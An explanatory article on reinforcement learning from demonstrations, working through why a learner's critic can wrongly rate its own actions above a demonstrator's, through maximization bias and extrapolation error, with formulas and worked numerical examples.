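# Why learners wrongly overrule their demonstrators: critic overestimation and extrapolation error

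## How a learner decides to overrule its demonstrator

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the learner tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Starting from nothing is slow, and in robotics it can fail outright, because an arm that moves at random may never finish the task that earns a reward. Engineers therefore often give the learner demonstrations, which are recorded actions of a person, a hand-written controller or an already trained policy. The demonstrator is whoever or whatever produced the recordings.

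A learner that only copies its demonstrator will do about as well as the demonstrator at best, so many systems also let the learner choose a different action wherever it estimates that action will earn more reward. Sometimes that estimate is wrong and the demonstrator's action was better. Many of these mistakes come from maximization bias, which results from treating the highest of several noisy estimates as accurate, or from extrapolation error, which is error in the estimated value of actions that the data do not cover.

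### A robot arm with a hundred demonstrations

In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide, lift and stack objects on a table. They recorded 100 demonstrations by having a person control the arm in virtual reality. They kept only runs they judged mostly correct, but some included dropped blocks, and in the sliding task only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded.

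Fifty times a second, the learner receives a state, which describes the current situation. Here, the state includes where the relevant objects are and where the block should go. The learner responds with an action, which here is four numbers, three for the position the gripper should move to and one for the distance between its fingers. A policy is a rule that turns states into actions. After each action, the learner receives a reward. In the lifting task, the reward is −1 for every step on which the block is 5 cm or more from its target and 0 otherwise, so the arm does best by getting the block there quickly and keeping it there.

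Rewards that come later count for less. The discount factor, written γ and set to 0.98 for this arm, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so a reward one second away (50 steps) carries about 36% of the weight of an immediate one. The Q-value of an action is the expected sum of these discounted rewards if the learner takes that action in a given state and follows a stated policy from then on:

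Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where s is the state, a the action, and r₀, r₁, r₂ the rewards in order.

Choosing well would be easy if the learner knew the true Q-values, but it has to estimate them. Nair and colleagues did this with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm that trains two neural networks together. The critic takes a state and an action and estimates the Q-value. The actor, which is the learner's policy, takes a state and outputs an action, and training shifts it towards actions the critic scores higher.

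The critic needs something to aim at. For each recorded step, DDPG computes the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next state, and π(s′) is the action that the actor would take there. Training then moves the critic's output for the recorded action closer to this number. Half of the target is an observation (the reward) and the other half is the critic's own estimate for the next state. This is bootstrapping. It spares the learner from waiting until the end of an episode to find out how things went, but it also means that the critic learns partly from itself.

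The arm in these experiments kept practising while it learned. Other learners cannot practise because it would be too dangerous, slow or expensive, so they have to learn from a fixed dataset. This is called offline, or batch, reinforcement learning.

### Filtering the demonstrations during training

The simplest way to use the recordings is to add a penalty whenever the actor's output differs from what the demonstrator did in the same state. Nair and colleagues did this, but they saw that the penalty alone would tie the actor to the demonstrations for good, dropped blocks included. So they applied it selectively, with a rule they named the Q-filter:

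L = Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) ]

The sum runs over a sample of demonstrated steps, where sᵢ is the state and aᵢ is the demonstrator's action. The squared term measures how far the actor's action is from the demonstrated one. The bracketed term equals 1 if the critic scores the demonstrated action above the actor's, and 0 otherwise. A step with a 0 drops out of the sum and no longer pulls the actor toward the demonstrated action.

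That disappearance is an override: the learner goes with its own action over the demonstrated one because the critic rates its own higher. It happens inside training, before the arm has moved, and it leaves the actor free to follow the critic in that state. (Even when the filter keeps a demonstration, the ordinary DDPG update still pushes the actor towards higher critic scores. The imitation term is only one of two forces.)

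The choice is starker in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026), which trains a real arm to pick up a USB plug and insert it into a port, using 20 demonstrations plus corrections that a human makes while the arm practises. For each sampled state, the method compares the actor's current action with one from the stored data and trains the actor to imitate the higher-scoring of the two. It doesn't blend the actions or require the winner to lead by any margin. If the actor's own action scores higher, the actor imitates itself, so the comparison doesn't change it. Wang and Wang acknowledge that noisy early estimates can make the method pick the worse target. They average several critics to reduce the noise, but the experiment to measure how much this helps was planned and not yet reported.

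### Following the critic on fixed data

A learner can overrule its demonstrator without any explicit comparison between the two. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, describe what happens when DDPG trains on fixed data. Its actor update looks for the policy that maximises the average of

Q(s, π(s))

over the states in the dataset. The demonstrated action does not appear in this expression at all. It competes as one action among all those the arm could take, and it survives only if the actor finds nothing that the critic scores higher. With a short list of possible actions the learner can simply pick the top score. With continuous ones, like the four numbers that drive the gripper, the actor climbs towards the top instead.

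So the learner here overrides the demonstrator by default and defers only when it has a special reason to. A learner that can practise will try an action it overrates, get less reward than it predicted and correct its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that a learner with fixed data never gets that correction.

Some departures from the recordings are failures to imitate rather than overrides, and they need a different explanation. An actor may miss the demonstrated action only because it has not trained enough, even though the critic still scores that action higher than the actor's own.

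### Choosing at run time

The comparison can also take place while the machine is running. In shared autonomy, a human pilot (the demonstrator) and an automated copilot control one machine together, and the system chooses between their actions at each step. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tests this on several tasks, including one with a simulated two-jointed arm. Only the pilot knows where the arm's fingertip should go. In principle, the copilot's action should replace the pilot's whenever its Q-value is at least as high. Since the Q-value depends on the target, the system checks every possible target and replaces the pilot's action only if the copilot's has a higher Q-value for all of them.

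The system in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) is more lenient in another way. It discards actions that the critic scores well below the best one, then executes the remaining action closest to the human's input. A person can therefore keep control even when the critic scores their action somewhat below the best.

A policy trained to imitate a human can take the human's place as demonstrator. *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh, 2023) first trains such a policy on human demonstrations. At every step, this policy and the learner each propose an action, and the robot executes the one with the higher Q-value. The method makes the same choice when computing the critic's targets. In a softer variant, the action with the higher Q-value is only more likely to be chosen. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration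 via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both versions. The basic idea appears earlier in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011), where the learner ignores its mentor whenever its own value estimate is higher than the mentor's.

### When an override is a mistake

All of these systems compare outputs of a critic, and the critic can be wrong about any of them. Take one state. Let D be the demonstrated action and L the learner's own, and write each estimate as the true value plus an error:

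estimate of D = Q(D) + e_D

estimate of L = Q(L) + e_L

An error is positive if the critic overestimates the action and negative if it underestimates it. Let the gap be the amount by which the demonstrated action is truly better:

gap = Q(D) − Q(L)

The learner overrides when its estimate of L is the higher one, that is, when Q(L) + e_L > Q(D) + e_D. Moving the true values to one side gives

e_L − e_D > gap

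If the gap is positive, the demonstrator's action was better, and overriding it is a wrongful override. This happens exactly when the error on the learner's action exceeds the error on the demonstrated action by more than the gap. The Q-filter also drops the demonstration at an exact tie, but this hardly matters in practice. The opposite mistake, wrongful deference, can occur when the gap is negative. The learner's action was better, but the errors favoured the demonstrated action by enough to make it look better.

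"Better" here means better by the reward that the designers gave the learner. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) measures an action's value the same way. Even a perfect critic can therefore rate a demonstrator's action as worse if the demonstrator cares about something the reward leaves out.

A Q-value depends on which policy acts after the first action, and the systems above assume different ones. DDPG's critic estimates the return if the actor takes over after that action, so a demonstrated grasp may be excellent and still have a low true Q-value if the actor would go on to drop the block. McMahan and colleagues instead score both actions as if a trained expert took over afterwards. They prove that their rule does no worse than a near-optimal pilot acting alone, but the proof assumes the expert's Q-values are known. In the notation above, this sets both errors to zero, so the condition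 for a wrongful override can never hold.

This example illustrates the condition using the lifting arm's reward and discount factor, with invented step counts and critic errors. Suppose that after the demonstrated action the block takes 20 steps to reach its target, with a reward of −1 per step, and then stays there. The true Q-value is −(1 − 0.98²⁰)/0.02, or about −16.6. After the learner's own action the block takes 30 steps, so the true Q-value is about −22.7. The demonstrated action is therefore better by 6.1. If the critic underestimates the demonstrated action by 1 and overestimates the learner's by 7, it outputs −17.6 for the demonstrated action and −15.7 for the learner's. The learner overrides the demonstrator because the errors differ by 8, which is more than the true gap of 6.1. The first row below shows this case, and the other rows change only the errors.

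| Error on demonstrated action | Error on learner's action | The critic's two estimates | Difference in errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +7 | −17.6 and −15.7 | 8 | wrongful override |
| −1 | +4 | −17.6 and −18.7 | 5 | learner defers |
| −7 | 0 | −23.6 and −22.7 | 7 | wrongful override |
| +9 | +17 | −7.6 and −5.7 | 8 | wrongful override |
| +10 | +10 | −6.6 and −12.7 | 0 | learner defers |

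In the third row, the critic values the learner's action correctly but undervalues the demonstrated one, which is enough to make the learner wrongly overrule the demonstrator. The fourth row adds 10 to both errors in the first row, and the decision stays the same. In the last row, the critic greatly overestimates both actions, but the learner still chooses correctly.

If a critic overestimates every action in a state by the same amount, the learner's decision there doesn't change, because the error cancels in e_L − e_D. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) makes the same point about learned policies generally. If all values are too high by the same amount, the preferences between actions stay the same, and there is no reason to expect worse behaviour. The paper adds that in practice the errors differ between states and actions. A plot showing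 that a critic's values are far too high is therefore reason to suspect that the learner is choosing badly, but establishing this requires knowing how the errors compare across actions.

The size of the gap matters as well. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a larger gap makes a learner less likely to confuse the best action with another, but makes the mistake more harmful when it happens. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) concludes that the real harm comes when the gap is about as large as the noise in the estimates, so that neither the chance of a mistake nor the resulting harm is small. That is reassuring only as long as the errors stay modest. The same work warns that errors can spread from state to state until even a much worse action looks best.

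One could respond by making overrides harder, and the tolerance that Reddy and colleagues build in does this. Their system rejects the human's action only if it falls short of the critic's top-scoring action by more than a fraction α of the spread between the highest and lowest scores in that state. Put into the condition above, with L as the top-scoring action, this becomes

e_L − e_D > gap + α × spread

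When α is 0, the margin is zero and the system takes the action the critic scores highest, while at 1 it always takes the human's action. Since the margin is a fraction of the spread, multiplying all the scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which action the system takes. Reddy and colleagues set α to 0.6 for the people who played a lunar-landing game with this copilot. They chose that value by judgement, to suit the difficulty of the game and the skill of an average player.

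## Maximization bias: picking the highest of several noisy estimates

A learner wrongly overrules its demonstrator when the critic overestimates the learner's action, relative to the demonstrated action, by more than the true difference in their values. Random errors alone would sometimes cause this, but it happens far more often because the learner picks the action with the highest estimate, which can be high either because the action is good or because the critic overestimates it. A person or a controller chose the demonstrated action without looking at the critic's estimates, so the critic's errors did not influence that choice.

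Maximization bias can make a critic overestimate, on average, the value of the action it ranks first, even when its estimate for each action is right on average.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). In the paper's simplest case, three options are all truly worth 0. An analyst estimates each option with an independent, normally distributed error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The disappointment is also proportional to the standard deviation of the error, so with three options and a standard deviation of 5 it would be about 4.2.

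Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers options of unequal value too. Let B be the option that is truly best and W the one with the highest estimate. Then

estimate(W) − value(W) ≥ estimate(W) − value(B) ≥ estimate(B) − value(B)

The left inequality holds because W cannot be worth more than B, and the right one holds because W has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages zero over many draws of the errors, so the other two average zero or more.

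The middle expression is the bias in the maximum. On average, the highest estimate is at least as high as the best option's true value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) derives this from Jensen's inequality, which applies because the maximum is a convex function of the estimates. The expression on the left is the disappointment, which can be larger than the bias in the maximum because W may be worth less than B.

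A mistake in the original paper shows how much this difference matters. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values lay one unit apart and reported an expected disappointment of 0.22. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes that figure to an error in their simulation model and replaces it with 0.54. (The 0.85 for three equal options stands.) Comparing the winning estimate with the true value of the best option, rather than the chosen one, gives 0.22. The remaining 0.32 comes from the 27% of cases in which the analyst picks a worse option. Those cases are the ones that matter for a learner with a demonstrator, so 0.54 is the relevant figure.

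### Overestimated targets in Q-learning

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the effect for Q-learning, an older algorithm that suits problems with a short list of actions. Where DDPG puts the actor's action into its target, Q-learning takes the highest estimate over all actions in the next state:

r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)

Thrun and Schwartz assumed that each estimate equals the correct value plus an independent error, equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. If all n actions are truly equal, the target is then too high by an average of

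γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The derivation starts by rescaling each error to run from 0 to 1. The highest of n such numbers lies below x with probability xⁿ, so its average is n/(n + 1). Converting back to the range −ε to ε gives 2εn/(n + 1) − ε, or ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). The target discounts the next state's value, which multiplies this by γ. The excess is a third of γε with two actions, two thirds with five, and about 82% with ten.

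When the actions differ in value, the formula gives an upper limit on the overestimation, which falls to zero if the error ranges of the best and second-best actions do not overlap. Thrun and Schwartz expected navigation tasks to come close to the limit, because many slightly different movements lead to almost equally good places. They expected games to stay well below it, because few moves are good. A gripper that can move to any of a thousand neighbouring positions looks more like the navigation case.

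Even small errors can make a learner fail at a long task. Discounting makes the values of neighbouring steps nearly equal, so a slight overestimate can reverse their order. Thrun and Schwartz analysed a worst case in which a learner must find a 60-step path to a goal worth 1, with five actions in each state. They expect Q-learning to fail there if ε exceeds 0.00943, whatever the discount factor.

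### Errors from any source

Thrun and Schwartz blamed the errors on function approximation, the use of a network or other fitted function instead of a table with one entry per action. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, showed that the bias also occurs with a table if the rewards are random. In his roulette test, the learner can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away for a reward of zero. After 100,000 updates to every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Reducing the learning rate more slowly only brought this down to about $9.60.

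Bootstrapping accounts for much of the size of these numbers, since every bet leads back to the same table, whose maximum value is already overestimated. The errors are nearly equal across bets, so they barely affect the learner's choice among them. But walking away has no error, because it ends the game with a known payoff. If a demonstrator had walked away, the learner would have overruled that decision because it valued betting more than $22 higher, although walking away is the best action.

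Van Hasselt distinguishes this from deliberate optimism, a common technique in which the designer gives uncertain actions a bonus so that the learner will try them. The bonus is meant for actions the learner has rarely tried, but in roulette the overestimates persisted for actions whose values it had updated 100,000 times.

Van Hasselt and colleagues later proved that the source of the error makes no difference. Suppose that m actions in a state are all truly worth V, that the errors in their estimates add up to zero, and that the average squared error is C, which is greater than zero. Then

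highest estimate ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1))

The theorem does not require the errors to be independent or random. For ten actions and C = 1, the highest estimate must be at least 1/3 too high. This minimum occurs when nine estimates are each 1/3 too high and the tenth is 3 too low. The guaranteed excess shrinks as the number of actions, m, grows because the bound describes such lopsided cases. With independent normal errors, the excess instead grows with the number of actions.

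They also produced the bias without any randomness. They gave ten actions identical true values that varied smoothly from state to state, then fitted a separate polynomial to each action, using exact values at a handful of states. Each action's sample left out a different pair of states, so the fitted curves disagreed between the sample points, and the highest of the ten lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched every sample exactly but overestimated more, because it swung further from the true values at unsampled states.

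The same authors tested DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network as its critic, on Atari video games. In the six games they plotted, DQN's value estimates ended up consistently above the discounted return its best policy earned. Random rewards could not have caused this, because the games are deterministic. In two of the games the estimates became extreme, and the scores fell when the overestimation set in.

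Q-learning with a table eventually reaches the correct values if it keeps trying every action and lowers its learning rate suitably. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, bounded overestimates and underestimates separately and found that the guaranteed rate of decay can be slower for overestimates, because the maximum can select them and pass them on. This compares two upper bounds, so overestimates need not decay more slowly in a given run, though in a textbook example they did stay larger for longer, averaged over ten runs. Lee's analysis assumes that the learner samples every action in every state with positive probability. A learner limited to fixed demonstrations doesn't meet that condition, and its estimates for actions missing from the data may never improve.

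### One demonstrated action against k untried ones

An invented example shows how this bias can lead a learner to overrule its demonstrator. The demonstrated action is worth 10, and the critic estimates it exactly. Each of k untried actions is worth 9, and the critic's estimates of them have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Limiting the errors to untried actions is a simplification, but errors do tend to be larger where data are missing.

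A single untried action looks better than the demonstrated one if its error exceeds 1, which has a probability of 16%. The chance that at least one of k looks better is

1 − 0.841ᵏ

where 0.841 is the probability that one error stays below 1. Every override in this example is wrongful, and each costs the learner exactly 1.

| Untried actions (k) | Chance of a wrongful override | Average rating of the best-looking untried action | Its average rating when it wins | Average true value of the learner's choice |
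|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 9.00 | 10.53 | 9.84 |
| 3 | 40% | 9.85 | 10.57 | 9.60 |
| 10 | 82% | 10.54 | 10.71 | 9.18 |

In every row, the critic is unbiased for every action and its noise is the same, yet with ten alternatives the learner overrules a better demonstrator four times out of five. A learner that always copied the demonstrator would get 10.

The result depends heavily on the size of the gap relative to the noise. If the ten untried actions were worth 8 instead of 9, the chance of an override would fall from 82% to 21%. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports the same dependence in a small learning problem, where overestimation was greater when there was more noise and when the actions' values were closer together. The example also assumes that no untried action is better than the demonstrated one. If some were, some overrides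 would be right, but the learner could not tell from the ratings which ones.

The fourth column of the table shows how wrong the critic is, on average, about an action that has won the comparison. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives this number for systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test questions. Suppose a rewrite is truly worse than the current version by an amount e, and the measurement noise also has standard deviation e. The expected error in the rewrite's score is zero before the comparison, but about 1.53e given that it wins. With e = 1, this is the top row of the table, where an untried action worth 9 gets an average rating of 10.53 when it beats the demonstrated one.

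The calculation is ordinary statistics, so it also applies to a critic as long as the errors are roughly normal. Hu and Tang tested a fuller version of it on 72 rewrites that their systems had accepted in the first round, before the same questions had influenced any earlier choice. With 16 test questions, the accepted rewrites' measured gains exceeded their gains on separate questions by an average of 9.1 percentage points, compared with a predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, the average was 3.2 points and the prediction was 3.8. The prediction was sometimes off by several points for single combinations of model and task, so Hu and Tang claim agreement only on average. They also found that after the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the current version. Most candidates were worse, as in the table, and a learner whose demonstrator is already good also faces mostly worse alternatives.

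### Correlated errors

The estimates for the ten untried actions had independent errors, which is unlikely for a real critic. One network produces all the estimates, so if it overestimates one action, it will often overestimate similar ones.

Smith and Winkler use two equally good options to show how the bias depends on the correlation between errors. The analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each option, always by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the chosen option's estimate is too high. If the errors always agree, that chance is 50% and the bias disappears. If they always disagree, the chosen option's estimate is always too high.

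In the example with ten untried actions, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in their ratings lowers the chance of a wrongful override from 82% to 54%, and the best-looking action's average rating from 10.5 to 10.1. With perfect correlation, the chance falls to 16%, the same as with a single untried action. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the rewrites competing in a round shared about 40% to 56% of their noise variance, partly because the system compared all of them with the same current version on the same questions. A critic's errors may correlate more or less than that.

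A wrongful override is less likely when the demonstrated action shares the error. Consider again a single untried action, but with the critic's estimate of the demonstrated action also having a standard deviation of 1. If the two errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful override is 24%. It falls to 16% at a correlation of 0.5 and about 1% at 0.9, because the shared part of the error cancels. An error that affects all the untried actions but not the demonstrated one doesn't cancel, so it makes the alternatives all look better or all look worse.

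### Continuous actions

A gripper that can move anywhere within its reach has infinitely many actions, so k can't be the number of actions. Instead, we can treat k as roughly the number of actions whose errors are distinct. The critic's output changes smoothly, so two gripper positions a millimetre apart will usually get almost the same error, while two positions at opposite ends of the table may get unrelated errors.

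This number can grow quickly with the size of the action. If each of the gripper's four numbers had ten settings with distinct errors, there would be 10,000 combinations. *QSIM* (2026), which deals with teams of learners whose joint actions multiply in the same way, proves that with M equally good actions and normal errors of standard deviation σ, the bias is at most

σ√(2 ln M)

For 10,000 combinations, this limit is 4.3 standard deviations. The proof doesn't need independent errors, so correlation cannot push the bias above the limit. The formula exaggerates the bias when there are few actions. Hu and Tang point out that for four candidates it gives 1.67, while the true expected maximum is 1.03. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of M, even a huge increase in M raises it only modestly.

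The noise may also differ between actions. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, treats the critic's value for each action as uncertain and bounds the overestimation that a policy causes by shifting towards high-scoring actions. The bound rises with the largest variance among the actions available in the next state, so one poorly estimated region of the action space can raise it even if the critic is accurate everywhere else. It also rises as the policy exploits the critic's scores more fully. Again, this is an upper limit, and the policy may never choose actions from the region that sets it.

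### An actor that never takes a maximum

The bias can also arise when an actor climbs towards higher scores in small steps, without ever comparing all the actions at once. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proved this under certain assumptions. The paper also introduced TD3, a successor to DDPG.

The proof compares two possible updates from the same starting policy. One follows the critic's gradient, the direction in which the critic's score rises fastest. The other follows the gradient of the true Q-value, which a real learner doesn't know. Call the resulting policies π_critic and π_true. Averaged over the states that the current policy visits,

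critic's score of π_critic ≥ critic's score of π_true ≥ true value of π_true ≥ true value of π_critic

The first inequality holds because, for a small enough step, moving along the critic's gradient raises the critic's score more than moving in any other direction. The last holds for the same reason, with the true value in place of the critic's score. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not, on average, underestimate the value of π_true. Together, the three inequalities imply that the critic's score for the policy it has just produced is at least as high as that policy's true value.

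Suppose an action consists of two numbers. Near the current action, the true value rises by 3 for each unit of the first number and doesn't depend on the second. The critic's value for the current action and its slope for the first number are correct, but its slope for the second number is 4 instead of 0. A step of length 0.1 along the true gradient changes only the first number and raises both the critic's score and the true value by 0.3. If the actor instead takes a step of the same length along the critic's gradient, the first number rises by 0.06 and the second by 0.08. The critic's score rises by 0.5 but the true value rises by only 0.18, so the critic overestimates the new action by 0.32.

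If the false slope had been −4, the actor would have moved the second number the other way, and the overestimate would again have been 0.32. So an error in the slope produces an overestimate each time, even if it is as likely to be positive as negative. The actor moves towards actions the critic overrates, much as an explicit maximum selects them. The Q-filter of Nair and colleagues compares the critic's estimates for the actor's action and the demonstrator's action, but training has moved only the actor's action in this way.

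The proof requires both steps to be small and equal in length. Fujimoto and colleagues make the lengths equal by normalising the gradients. Without normalisation, the proof needs the stricter condition that the critic matches the true value on average for every policy along a stretch from the current one towards π_true. The assumption about the middle inequality matters most, because a critic that starts far below the true value can still be too low after the actor's step. The proof also doesn't establish how large the bias is, and its inequalities allow a bias of zero.

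Fujimoto and colleagues measured the bias in practice by training DDPG for a million time steps on Hopper-v1 and Walker2d-v1, which simulate a one-legged and a two-legged robot. During training, they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes of the current policy, started from states in the learner's stored experience. The critic's average was clearly higher in both tasks. Their own variant, which trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, greatly reduced the difference.

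These averages don't show how much of the excess came from the actor moving toward actions with higher estimates and how much from errors that built up over many updates. The experiment also had no demonstrator, so it can't show how often the overestimates would have reversed a choice between two actions. But the learner's estimates were too high even though it was practising throughout and had the chance to correct them.

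## Extrapolation error: values for actions the data do not contain

In most of the examples so far, the critic's errors were random noise around the true value. A fixed set of recordings may also contain no example of an action in a given state. The critic still outputs a value for that action, based on its initialization or on what it has learned about other actions, and this value can be far from the true one.

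Fujimoto and colleagues named this problem extrapolation error in the paper that introduced BCQ, a method for learning from fixed data. They define it as error that enters value learning because the recorded states and actions differ from those the current policy would visit and choose. It enters through the target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)). The reward and the next state come from a recording, but the actor supplies the action π(s′). If the data contain nothing like that action in that state, the critic trains towards a guess. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement? (2026)* warns that value estimates can also rely on extrapolation wherever the data represent an action only weakly.

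### Three causes, and why reweighting repairs only one

Fujimoto and colleagues trace extrapolation error to three causes. The first is absent data. If the recordings contain few examples similar to a given action in a given state, the estimated value of that action can be arbitrarily bad.

The second source of extrapolation error is model bias, which affects demonstrated actions too. Suppose a grasp holds the block half the time, but held it in three of the four recorded attempts. The learner averages over those attempts, so it values the grasp as if it worked 75% of the time.

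The third is training mismatch. Training minimises the critic's average squared error over the recorded steps, so an action that makes up 1% of those steps has about 1% of the influence on the fit. If the actor comes to prefer that action, it relies on a value estimate that training has done little to make accurate.

Reweighting can help with training mismatch. Suppose 100 recorded steps in one state contain action A 90 times, action B 10 times and action C never. To evaluate a policy that picks A and B equally often, the learner can multiply each A example by 0.5/0.9 and each B example by 0.5/0.1, so that each action counts for 50 examples. It can't do this for a policy that picks C, because there are no examples of C to reweight. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Frictional Q-Learning*, also stress that reweighting cannot reconstruct missing actions. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that fixed data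 allow accurate evaluation of only some policies.

The same limit applies to inverse probability weighting, a standard way of judging a new policy from old records. The method scores the new policy only on records where the old policy made the same choice, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) explain in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. This works if the old policy chose partly at random. But if the old policy took an action only once in a hundred times, that one record gets a weight of 100, and the result depends heavily on luck.

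### The environment that the data imply

To measure the error exactly, Fujimoto and colleagues analyse a learner that keeps a separate table entry for every state and action. They compare the true environment, M, with a second one, M_B, which they construct from the data. In M_B, an action leads to each next state as often as it did in the recordings:

p_B(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

Here N(s, a) counts the recordings of action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) counts those in which s′ came next. If a was never recorded in s, both counts are zero and the formula is undefined. M_B then ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the initial table entry for that state and action.

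The extrapolation error is the policy's true value minus its value in M_B:

ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q_B(s, a)

This reverses the sign convention used for e_D and e_L above, so a negative ε means that the learner overestimates the action. Expanding both values by one step and rearranging gives a recursive formula. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, it is

ε(s, a) = Σ [p(s′) − p_B(s′)] · [r + γQ_B(s′, π(s′))] + γ Σ p(s′) ε(s′, π(s′))

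Both sums run over the possible next states s′, which have probability p(s′) in M and p_B(s′) in M_B. The first sum is the error that arises at this step. Each term is the data's error in the probability of a next state, multiplied by the reward and later value that M_B assigns to that outcome. The second sum is error inherited from the next states.

Suppose holding the block is worth 10, dropping it is worth 0, and the learner knows both values exactly. The true value of the grasp is 5, but its value in M_B is 7.5. The first sum is (0.5 − 0.75) × 10 + (0.5 − 0.25) × 0 = −2.5, and the second is zero. For an untried action, the formula reduces to the true value minus the starting value.

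A policy's overall error is the average size of ε over the states it visits and the actions it takes there. Lemma 1 in the paper shows that this error is zero for all possible rewards if and only if the data imply the correct probability of each next state for every one of those states and actions. The lemma covers all possible rewards because a wrong probability can be harmless under particular ones. If a dropped block were worth as much as a held one, for example, misjudging the chance of a drop would cause no error. Gaps in the data also cause no error if the policy never reaches them.

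Matching the probabilities exactly may take infinitely many recordings if outcomes are random, but one recording is enough if each action always has the same outcome. It follows (Theorem 2) that in a deterministic environment, a policy has zero error for all possible rewards if and only if the data contain every action it takes in every state it reaches. Fujimoto and colleagues call such a policy batch-constrained. At least one exists if the starting state is in the data and every recorded step either ends the episode or leads to a state in the data. Demonstrations stored as complete episodes satisfy the second condition.

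In a deterministic environment, a learner can calculate the exact value of repeating a recorded episode. Its estimates for actions missing from the data may be wrong, so BCQ keeps the learner close to recorded actions.

### Starting values that never change

By Theorem 1 in the same paper, Q-learning on fixed data converges, under the usual conditions, to the optimal values for M_B, which may differ from those for M. No recorded step updates the entry for an untried action, so that entry keeps its starting value however long training lasts.

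In this invented example, the demonstrated action is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the learner's estimate of it settles at 10. The same state has one untried action, and the example covers two starting values and two true values for it.

| Starting value of the untried action | Its true value | Learner's choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | untried action | wrongful override |
| 0 | 2 | demonstrated action | correct deference |
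| 15 | 20 | untried action | correct override |
| 0 | 20 | demonstrated action | wrongful deference |

The learner overrides the demonstrator whenever the starting value exceeds 10, regardless of the untried action's true value. It therefore makes the same decision for the same reason in the first and third rows, and only by luck is one a success and the other a mistake.

Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error can even help a learner that can practise and correct its estimates, because overrating actions leads it to explore parts of the environment it knows little about.

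Whether starting every entry at 0 is cautious depends on the rewards. With the lifting arm's reward of −1 per step, no action can be worth more than 0. If the arm's critic were a table that started at 0, it would give every untried action the highest possible value, well above the demonstrated action's −16.6. A cautious starting value would be −50, the discounted total for an arm that never gets the block to its target.

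### Values borrowed from other actions

A neural network uses the same weights to estimate the value of every action, rather than storing a separate entry for each. Training on demonstrated actions therefore also changes its estimates for all the others.

Suppose an action is a single number between 0 and 1, and in some state the data contain only two actions, 0.1 with a value of 8 and 0.2 with a value of 9. The line through these points rises by 1 for every 0.1, so it predicts 17 at action 1.0. If that action is truly worth 2, the learner replaces a demonstrated action worth 9 with one worth 2. If the two demonstrated values were swapped, the line would predict 0 at action 1.0, and the learner would defer to the demonstrator even if that action were truly worth 20. As with the table, the prediction does not depend on the true value at 1.0.

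The line also magnifies small errors in the estimates for the demonstrated actions. If the estimate at 0.1 were too low by 0.1 and the estimate at 0.2 were too high by 0.1, the prediction at 1.0 would rise by 1.7, from 17 to 18.7.

A critic can also base an action's value in one state on data about the same action in another state. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method that estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded uses of that action, with more weight on similar states. The example has two states and two actions, here called press and return. Pressing in the first state earns a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, where the best action is to return, which earns 0. The data contain one example of each step, so they show only optimal behaviour.

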